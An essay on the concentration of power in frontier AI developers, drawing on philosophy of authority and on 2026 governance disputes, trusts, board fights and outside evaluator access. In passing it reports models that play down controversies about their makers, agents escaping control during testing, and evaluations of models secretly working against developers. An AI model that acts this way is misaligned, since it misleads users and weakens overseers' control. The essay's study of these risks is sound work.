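Telling people about the bias made them better at predicting that the other side would be biased, but they did not correct their own estimates. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of negotiations that failed from 35% to 4%.

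Babcock and Loewenstein found the same bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When each side listed nearby school districts it considered comparable to its own, the districts the unions listed paid teachers about $700 a year more on average than those the boards listed. Neither side had to lie, because each could choose reasonable comparisons that happened to suit it.

Training does not remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found it in lawyers as well as law students. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law review article, describes an experiment in which law students randomly assigned to one side of a mock appeal came to think that both the evidence and morality favoured that side. It also describes psychologists who, when they believed the prosecution had hired them, rated criminal defendants as more dangerous.

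AI developers are in a similar position. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies publicly commit to much the same responsible purpose, while competition gives them reasons to act otherwise. Suppose five developers each judge which of them is the most responsible, and each uses a different measure: safety research, security, openness, wide access or willingness to delay a release. All five can sincerely rank themselves first, just as each side in Pennsylvania could choose convenient neighbours. On any single measure, at least four of them are wrong, and fairly modest overconfidence of this kind is enough to make joining the race harmful.

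*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) assumes that companies' motives other than profit would rarely push against responsible development, so it treats a company that cares only about profit as a kind of worst case. The argument for being first gives a reason to doubt this assumption. A company that only wants money can settle for second place if it pays well, but one that believes its rivals will ruin the world has a moral reason to hurry.

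A developer might try to correct its bias by asking an AI model for an impartial opinion, but it should probably not ask its own model. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) finds that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI play down controversies about the company that made them, while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google do not. The paper does not establish why, but one possibility it considers is that the models developed a goal of protecting their makers' reputations without anyone intending it.

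### The One Ring

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, is more worried about the loss of outside pressure. His essay *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* compares a single dominant AGI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. Altman later made the same comparison with the race to control AGI. Cotton-Barratt calls his essay deliberately one-sided and accepts that a single dominant project might be inevitable, or even the best option.

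Cotton-Barratt observes that most people behave fairly well, even though nobody has a reliable way to give a person good values. He thinks this is largely because people have roughly similar amounts of power and depend on one another. Someone who cheats or bullies loses friends, customers and allies, and over time this shapes what people want as well as what they do. A project that could dominate everyone would no longer need their cooperation, so its leaders would lose much of what had kept their aims close to the common good. He thinks the same is true of institutions.

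He says he arrived at this picture by thinking it through and asking language models about prominent theories, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. It does fit the historical cases in which rulers kept their promises mainly while someone else had the power to make them.

It also makes a developer's present conduct harder to interpret. A company that publishes its safety tests today may do so because it is honest, or because its customers, staff and regulators expect it to. Both probably play a part, and even the company's leaders may not know how much each contributes until the pressure is gone.

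Cotton-Barratt adds that a project with great power, or one that people expect to have it, may attract people who want to control it, and that even a few of them could matter. As an invented example, suppose that 5 out of 100 qualified people would abuse control of the project, and that 60% of those five would seek the job, compared with 10% of the other 95. About 3 of the 12 or 13 candidates would then be dangerous, which is 24% instead of 5%. So even if the founder is trustworthy, the successor may not be.

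He does not rule out starting such a project, but he would trust the decision more if the people making it admitted that taking so much power from everyone else is a kind of evil, even when the alternatives are worse. He thinks even well-meaning people have incentives to overlook this, since they are unlikely to imagine themselves abusing power.

### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects an intelligence explosion soon, worked at OpenAI until 2024. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he writes that he once thought the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was to make sure good people got it first. He now expects the situation to be so chaotic that "even good guys will be tempted to abuse their power".

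His reasons concern circumstances more than character. He expects the first company with AGI to keep it secret for months because it fears a public backlash, a government shutdown or faster competition. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely believe, wrongly, that its AI was under control. If the AI did obey them, they could use it to take over the government, but they might also face smaller temptations. For example, they might fear that if they gave up power they would go on trial for reckless decisions they had made along the way, and ask the AI how to avoid that. They could hold on to power this way without wanting to rule the world, because each attempt to protect themselves would give them another reason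 to keep control.

He also used to think that openness about AGI would make rivals race harder. He now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government would probably find out even if the American public did not. So he wants companies to reveal what their best internal models can do and let thousands of outside researchers study them, while keeping the models secure. He admits that the same small, biased group would still make the decisions, though many more people could criticise them. He says he is not confident in any of this.

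### If somebody will hold the power anyway

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay replied that openness would not spread power, because whoever chooses a superintelligence's goals would still hold it. On this view, developers who promise to make an AI loyal to humanity ask for the same trust as developers who make it loyal to themselves and promise to be kind. The reader saw no existing method for faithfully combining everyone's wishes on such a scale, and expected a small group to decide.

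If that is right, the warning that power corrupts applies equally to Anthropic, OpenAI, the American government and the Chinese government, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them. Supporters of premise 3 can say that they never claimed anyone would be morally perfect, only that somebody would be better than the alternative.

The experiments give some support to the case from good intentions. Honest leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' study began by taking less, and extra power does not seem to have affected them more than others, so they probably still took less at the end. Character can therefore be a reason to choose one leader over another, even if it does not protect that leader from temptation. Some people also restrain themselves. Of the 67 leaders with extra power who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 13 never took it, although it paid well and they were anonymous. President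 Truman did not use the atomic monopoly to start a preventive war, although practical limits also restrained him.

But 13 out of 67 is fewer than one in five, and nobody has shown how to identify them in advance. Outsiders can more easily find out whether a board can dismiss the chief executive, whether staff can speak publicly, and whether a court or a rival could still stop the project. If two groups seem equally well-meaning, these checks are a better basis for choosing between them than either group's opinion of itself.

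## Do good intentions give anyone the right to rule?

Outsiders have no good way to tell which developers would stay decent once nobody could stop them. But suppose they could tell, and one company is as wise and kind as its founders hope. Its AI finds a cure for tuberculosis, which the company gives away. The company also believes, correctly, that rival AI projects would cause a catastrophe, so it uses its AI to disable them all. Nobody gets hurt, and no rival can start again without the company's permission. Philosophers disagree about whether even this company would have the right to disable its rivals and decide whether they can restart.

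The cure is the easier half of the example to justify, because patients can refuse it and a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent. When the company blocks its rivals, it makes a decision for everyone and enforces it. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) distinguishes authority from legitimacy, and such a decision would need both. Authority is the moral power to give other people duties by issuing commands. Legitimacy, in his narrow sense, is moral permission to issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. A company could be able to switch off every rival's computers without having either authority or legitimacy.

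### Rule by those who know

In the *Republic*, written in about 375 BC, Plato compares democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned navigation, and they call the one man who has learned it a useless stargazer. Plato thought governing was a skill like navigation or medicine, so those who have mastered it should govern. He also worried about temptation, so his rulers own no private wealth, train until they are fifty, and would rather study philosophy than rule.

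Plato would ask whether the company knows what is good for people, which is different from knowing how to build AI. A navigator knows how to reach a port, but the passengers usually choose which port. Plato later became more doubtful about rule by the wise. In the *Laws*, his last work, he wrote that even someone who had mastered the art of government would not stay faithful to it if they had absolute power and answered to nobody.

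The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended a more modest view, which does not require rulers to be wiser in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes his main claim, the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the first person's directives than by judging for themselves. Someone with tuberculosis already has reasons to get well and to avoid infecting others. If they would act on those reasons better by following a doctor's instructions than by deciding each day whether to take their pills, the instructions can bind them.

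Raz attaches conditions that limit this a good deal:

- The directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who must obey. The company could tell patients to finish their treatment, but it could not tell them to buy its shares.
- Getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. A computer that chose better spouses than people do would still have no authority over whom they marry. This condition answers the difficulty that Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, puts at the centre of his theory, which is how anything could justify subjecting one person's will to another's.
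- Authority varies with the person and the subject. In Raz's own example, an expert pharmacologist may not be bound by the government's rules on drug safety, even if everyone else is.

Raz's theory gives the company a serious claim to authority over its rivals. They already have strong reason not to cause a catastrophe, and if they would avoid one more reliably by obeying the company, they ought to stop when it tells them to. But this authority would cover only dangerous AI projects, and perhaps not those of a rival that understood the danger equally well.

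The rivals would also need some way of knowing that the company was right. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority rests on making up for other people's unreliability, so that authority fails if those people would face much the same problem in obeying the expert. Someone who cannot judge whether an AI is safe probably cannot judge which company's safety team to believe either. Peter adds in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern questions on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. Nobody has governed a world with superintelligence, so how to do it is surely one of those questions.

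### The argument from necessity

A passer-by who sees a fire through a window may break down the door to put it out. The passer-by doesn't have to be elected or especially wise, as long as there is a fire and nobody is better placed to deal with it. Soares uses this kind of argument to defend a small group that stops all dangerous AI projects.

Some philosophers justify the state itself in a similar way, using what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls functionalist theories. They argue that a state may rule without its subjects' consent if its rule is necessary for something morally urgent, such as peace or basic justice, because a few stubborn people should not be able to prevent everyone else from having courts and police.

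A. John Simmons, who thinks authority requires consent, objects with the example of a state that annexes its neighbour's territory and then governs it justly. Most people feel that the state had no right to do so. Functionalists can reply that people feel this way because real annexations nearly always bring injustice and violence. But everything goes well in the example of the company, so anyone who still objects must have another reason. Anna Stilz offers one, which is that political institutions must in some way reflect the judgements and priorities of the people who live under them.

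Simmons also argues that even if people have a duty to support human rights, Amnesty International cannot demand membership fees from someone who never joined. Similarly, the need for somebody to stop dangerous AI projects does not oblige everyone to obey any particular company. Critch criticised plans for a pivotal act on similar grounds.

The argument from necessity is still a good one in some emergencies, but it would need at least four things:

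- **A real emergency.** The danger has to be grave and close, and people other than the rescuer should be able to examine the evidence.
- **No better alternative.** If there is time to call the fire brigade, or to persuade a government to act, the rescuer should do that.
- **A limit in time.** Putting out a fire gives nobody the right to stay and run the household.
- **Accountability afterwards.** The rescuer has to explain what happened, accept other people's judgement and perhaps pay for the door.

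It also matters who started the fire. In many countries, the law restricts the defence of necessity for people who created the danger themselves.

The company in the example meets the first condition and may meet the second. It fails the others because it keeps its veto over new projects indefinitely and nobody can hold it accountable. Its case would be much stronger if it had disabled the projects for two years and then handed the decision to governments. Even then, people would have needed a reason to believe in advance that it would do so.

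### Mill on the good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill accepts a version of the argument from necessity. He allows a temporary dictatorship in extreme need, if the dictator uses the power solely to remove whatever prevents the nation from being free. His examples are Solon of Athens and Pittacus of Mytilene. Unlike the company, which appointed itself, both men were chosen by their fellow citizens, and both gave up their power.

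Mill, however, firmly rejected the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good monarch could be guaranteed. For the sake of argument, he granted the despot good laws, honest officials and light taxes. He pointed out that such a ruler would also have to be all-seeing, with only 24 hours in the day, but he granted that too. An AI running in millions of copies might come close to being all-seeing.

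Mill objected that the result would be a superhuman ruler managing "the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He thought that few people think hard about public questions unless their thinking might have some effect, and that people stop caring about their country when they have nothing to do for it. Later in the same chapter, *That the Ideally Best Form of Government Is Representative Government*, he observes that a bad despot may leave people alone once he has his luxuries, but a good one "insists on doing them good". Mill thought a good despot did more harm than a bad one in an advanced country. In his view, the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to resist his much worse successor, Tiberius.

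A kind ruler might try to avoid this by allowing a free press and elected councils. Mill replied that public opinion would then sometimes turn against the ruler. A ruler who gave way would no longer be a despot, and one who refused would have to suppress the opposition or face a lasting conflict. A company that promises to consult the public would face the same choice the first time the public disagreed with it about something important.

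Mill offers little evidence for his psychological claims, and some of them are plain prejudice, such as his claim that "Orientals" are the most envious people in the world. He also exempted colonies, where Britain was practising the despotism he described. A single cure and a single ban would probably not make anyone passive, and people who recover from tuberculosis have more energy for public life. His argument is much stronger against letting a company or its AI make most of the important decisions for decades.

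### Being right and being the boss

Estlund's objection applies even if nobody becomes passive. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than others which ones those are. But his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it a fallacy to conclude that people may rule because they know best.

Estlund explains the gap between the two with a test: a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Many mistaken views qualify, but crazy or vicious ones, such as the belief that one race should rule another, do not. He argues that even if the pope knew exactly what God wanted, that would not entitle anyone to force atheists to obey Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can reasonably doubt that the pope knows.

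The company in the example fails this test. It is the wisest developer, but people who cannot inspect its models or motives can reasonably doubt that.

Estlund thinks a procedure needs more than fairness to have authority. A coin toss is fair, but nobody would let one settle the law. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken. The verdict is binding partly because trials tend to find the truth more often than chance would, in a way that is acceptable to all qualified points of view. Democracy has to make better decisions than any other procedure that passes this acceptability test, but it doesn't have to make better decisions than the company.

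A defender of the company might appeal to another of Estlund's ideas, normative consent. Estlund argues that if it would be wrong for someone to refuse to accept an authority, they come under it even without agreeing. So the company could claim that refusing its authority would be wrong when the alternative is a catastrophe. But Estlund says that normative consent creates only a duty to obey, not permission to use force. The company would need a separate justification for disabling its rivals' computers.

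The economist Bryan Caplan criticizes the test in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He finds "because I know best" a more satisfactory reason to rule than "because there are more of us", provided it is true. Caplan considers many of the public's economic views at least moderately crazy, and asks how wrong a majority can be before it stops counting as reasonable. This is a fair question, because Estlund has not fully specified which points of view qualify. But letting the company answer it would be worse, since the company could disqualify anyone who disagreed with it, much as the Bolsheviks disqualified workers who voted for other parties.

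### Kind masters and bad rulers

Mill wrote that a good despot's subjects could never forget that they were "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master". The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom around a similar thought in *Republicanism* (1997). On his view, a person is unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with their choices, even if that power is never used. He later illustrated this with Nora, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and lets her do nearly everything she wants, but the law of the time let him stop her whenever he liked.

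Every AI researcher in the example is in Nora's position, and so are the patients if the company could withdraw its cure. A kinder company would not change this, because both groups would still depend on its kindness.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so people lose almost no freedom if the company will almost certainly never interfere. Pettit would answer that it matters why interference is unlikely. People who are safe because they could go to court can deal with the company without fear or deference, but people whose safety depends on its current goodwill have a reason to flatter it.

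Karl Popper thought Plato's question, "Who should rule?", had misled philosophers. It invites answers such as the wise, the workers or the most responsible laboratory. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper asked instead how people can organise their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought the great merit of democracy was that people can remove a government without bloodshed. According to Cato Unbound's summary of his view, the philosopher Loren Lomasky similarly thinks it is good enough that ignorant voters can "throw the rascals out".

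A practical advantage of Popper's question is that we can answer it without settling whether the company is good. The company fails either way, because nobody can remove it. The best reply from the company's supporters is that a vote can correct a mistake only if the voters survive it. That is true, and a reason to prevent some mistakes in advance. But permanent control by one company would be another mistake that voters could not correct.

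### Where the theories part

Changing the example shows where these theories disagree. Suppose an elected international body, rather than the company, blocks the dangerous projects. Voters can dismiss it, but it is less competent than the company and has a 1% chance of missing a project that causes a catastrophe.

Estlund, Pettit and Popper all have reason to prefer the elected body. Plato would prefer the company, and Raz's theory might too, at least where obeying the company would keep people safer. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, considers this a fault in Raz's theory, because democratic decisions have a claim on people that doesn't depend entirely on how sound they are. Someone who argues from necessity would ask what the catastrophe is. If it is a bad recession, 1% is worth accepting to keep control of the people in charge, but many people would hesitate if it is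 human extinction.

Suppose the company had first held a fair worldwide referendum in which 80% of voters gave it permanent power over AI. This would considerably weaken the complaint that it had appointed itself. Pettit and Popper would still object, because the voters' children could not take the power back. Mill would object too, because he allowed emergency dictators only for a strictly limited time.

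### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies argued in public over whether people should hand decisions to AI systems themselves. On 25 November, Madison Mills (2026) described in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI prevents disasters better than any person can, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which people should let drive if they prove safer. Their argument is very close to Raz's, but it leaves out his conditions.

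The report also mentioned an old internal slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, attributes it to Jared Kaplan and reports that the phrase appears in brackets in a question about the company's vision for a better world in 5, 10 or 15 years. Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's safety policy and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. It may have been partly a joke. The slide is weak evidence of Anthropic's plans, though it suggests how at least one senior person was thinking.

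Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints his post in full. In it, he noted that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better decisions. He doubted this, but wrote that even if it were true, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI. His argument is essentially Estlund's, and it would also rule out government by a wise company.

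Amodei distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he often favours automation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that he did not discuss his remark in February that people should want to "turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake. But the distinction explains that remark. Raz's theory also allows someone to follow an expert on one subject without accepting the expert as a ruler. Amodei had said before that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

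The harder problem is that many small handovers could add up to a large one. A hospital, a bank and a ministry might each have good reason to follow an AI's advice, and each could in principle stop. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. If he is right, there would still be elections, but voters who could not tell whether their government was doing well would have little use for the power to remove it. Popper's test therefore requires people to understand enough to notice a bad ruler, as well as a legal way to remove one.

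Amodei's critics at other companies do not have a clear answer to this either. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang of Meta also rejected one, but both their companies sell AI that does more and more without supervision. Mowshowitz argues that no laboratory has a workable alternative to letting AI take charge, and that when the laboratories talk about democracy, they are mostly hoping somebody will think of one. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

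### Did anyone vote for this?

Lovely objects in Obsolete that if AI is as transformative as Amodei believes, a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build it. Amodei and a few others have already made that choice for everyone, and the public can now only suggest adjustments. Anthropic once helped gather about 1,000 Americans to propose changes to the principles it gives its AI, but the company decided what to do with their proposals.

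Lovely also argues that, if Amodei's forecasts are right, powerful AI will arrive before the institutions that are supposed to govern it. Amodei told CBS in September that some joint oversight by democratic governments might be the right direction, but that it would take years. He has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year.

The obvious reply is that most technologies, including the printing press, the car and the internet, were never put to a vote. If inventors had needed a majority's permission, the world would probably have fewer useful inventions, and powerful people would have blocked some to protect themselves. Democracies usually let people build things and then regulate the results. Legislators could ban frontier AI, and that they have not is a kind of democratic decision. Lovely is sure that the public would vote no, but gives no direct evidence. Castro cites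 a poll in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, which is a different question.

This is a good reply for ordinary technologies, because people can ban a dangerous car after the first accidents. But democracies require a licence before anyone opens a nuclear power station or sells a new medicine, since many of the people at risk had no part in the decision. Somebody who answers to the public has to approve each one first, though it doesn't take a referendum. No American law requires a company to get such approval before it trains a frontier model.

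A national vote would not fully settle the matter either. Americans could approve a superintelligence that put everyone else in the world at risk, and people in Kenya or Brazil would have had no say. If Americans voted against it, a Chinese company might still build one. Developers argue that they have to build it because they believe somebody will, whether or not the public agrees.

AI companies have some evidence that they looked for a better alternative. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI leaders urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint, and the US government has refused to slow development. But the same companies helped create the emergency by racing one another, and they have set no date for giving up the power they gain. Their argument is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's own principle that nobody may sacrifice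 legitimacy for security. Under that principle, a company cannot excuse its lack of public permission by saying that the world would be less safe without the company. The more dangerous a developer believes AI to be, the less it can rely on the comparison with the printing press.

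## What could make a promise to share control believable?

AI companies have set no date for giving up the power they may gain, but several have promised to share it, and some have set up boards, trusts and outside inspectors to enforce that promise. A company makes the promise while it still needs investors, staff and public goodwill, but has to keep it later, when it may need none of them. This is an example of the commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because whoever makes it will later be able and tempted to break it.

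Invented numbers can show how a company's success can weaken its promise to share control. Suppose the company would gain $1 billion by breaking its word today, with a 50% chance that a court would then make it pay $5 billion. The average penalty would be $2.5 billion, so even a selfish company would keep the promise. Now suppose the company builds superintelligence, and the gain rises to $1 trillion. Governments have come to depend on its AI, so the chance that anyone enforces the promise falls to 5%. The penalty would have to be more than $20 trillion to deter the company.

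An honest company might keep its promise anyway, but outsiders can't tell in advance which companies are honest, so an honest company has its own reason to want somebody who can hold it to its word. Charles II of England stopped repaying his bankers in 1672, and they could do little about it. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gained much more control over taxes and spending. Within nine years the government's debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million, mostly to pay for a war with France. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that lenders trusted the Crown with more money because it had less power to cheat them.

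In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, quotes James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" could restrain people with power, and favours checking power with power. A written promise is therefore worth most if someone independent can enforce it and would still be strong enough to do so after the company had succeeded. It also helps if the company has already kept the promise once when doing so meant giving up something valuable.

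### Promises that companies write for themselves

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI later cited this clause as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

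It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Altman did not repeat it in the principles he published in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and Altman's principles allow for periods of working with other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI has not withdrawn the clause or said what would now trigger it.

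The clause was weak even in 2018, because OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. Some forecasters now expect AI to beat top experts at virtually every task within a couple of years. If they are right, the clause may soon apply, but OpenAI could still say that no rival is ahead of it, or that the one ahead is not safe. The clause also covers only the case in which OpenAI is losing and includes no promise about what OpenAI would do if it won.

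OpenAI once had a limit on profits that would have applied if it had built advanced AI first. From 2019, its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and the non-profit would receive the rest. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the limit with ordinary shares, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company.

The change matters most if OpenAI is extraordinarily successful. Suppose the old limits would have let investors take $1 trillion in total, an invented figure. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the limit, but would get $2.6 trillion from a 26% stake. If the company paid out only $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the limit, but would get $260 billion from its stake. (This leaves out extra shares that the Foundation can claim if the share price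 rises a great deal.) The limit lasted six years, and OpenAI removed it before it had cost investors anything. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured.

Anthropic has revised its promises too. In 2023 it committed to defining the safeguards for its fourth level of danger before its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having fully defined the fourth-level safeguards. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed its system in October 2024. Companies do learn things that make old rules look foolish, but outsiders have to trust that a company changed a rule for that reason and not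 because the rule was inconvenient.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a firmer arrangement in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), in which a company would sign a binding contract to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever became a noticeable fraction of the world economy. Signing early would cost little, because any one company is unlikely to earn such profits. No frontier developer appears to have signed such a contract. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have said they will give away 80% of their wealth, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. These are large gifts, but giving away money does not require a company to share control.

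### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and its members owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, they acted after he allegedly misled them, including about whether one director wanted another removed.

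About 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Sam Altman. Microsoft had offered to hire anyone who left, and many employees were about to sell shares at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left the board. A later investigation found that his conduct did not require his removal, though employees reportedly had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

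The directors may have been wrong about Altman, and they hardly explained themselves at the time. But their failure shows that a legal power is weak if the people who do the work refuse to accept it. The staff had so much power because OpenAI could not run without them. A company whose AI did most of the research would have less to fear from a walkout, and a similar dispute there might depend mostly on whose instructions the AI followed.

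The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's new structure in October 2025. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model (CalMatters, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). Critics told CalMatters that the company could still end up controlling the Foundation. At the start, nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so they would often be checking their own decisions.

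The state officials are more independent. Musk tried to hold OpenAI to its founding promise but lost because he sued too late, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). An attorney general can act for the public. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had approved the restructuring, sued both the company and the Foundation. Mainly because of the attack on Hugging Face, he accuses them of misleading the public about safety and of testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

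International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000, a trivial amount for a company valued at $852 billion. A court might count many more violations, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

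### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its mission even when this costs shareholders money. The trust is designed to have five trustees, who hold a single special share that pays them nothing and that they cannot sell. The share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

The details in Anthropic's filing for its share sale make this majority less secure than it sounds. Head Topics describes a board of seven:

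- The trust elects three directors by itself.
- Other shareholders elect three. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of these votes, so they can decide the result.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to act through the board, and if the founders' three directors supported him, it would need the vote of the seventh director, whose appointment the founders could have vetoed. The trust can block a great deal if its own three directors hold firm, but it probably cannot remove a founder whom the other founders want to keep.

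The arrangement protects Anthropic well against investors who want it to take more risks. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that once most of the founders have gone, shareholders will elect only about a third of the directors each year, which would slow a hostile takeover. But the rules also give the founders more control than they would have in an ordinary company, and this would help a founder who changed for the worse after years in power.

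Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Head Topics that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. The trust has not yet faced an open conflict with the founders, so nobody knows whether its trustees would fare better than OpenAI's directors did.

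### Letting outsiders in

A trust or a regulator can act only on what it knows. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR had company computers, desks and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November.

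The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR and Apollo each have a team of six. These terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
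| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers |
| Off limits | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would | Freely only with pre-approved staff |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Facts learned from staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
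| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable |

Both evaluators can tell the public if they think a redaction has weakened their conclusions. Otherwise, a company could remove the most alarming finding and leave a report that looks complete. Partial access can still be valuable. METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research changed forecasts even though Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

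OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI responds that the field has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

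Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that AI companies choose their evaluators, who can only publish what they find, whereas banks cannot choose their examiners and can be fined or closed by the regulator. Publishing may be enough while a company cares about its reputation, but a company with a decisive strategic advantage might ask the evaluators to leave.

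### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking the company's intellectual property.

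OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company adds that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers say they worked within the norms of the time and discussed their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

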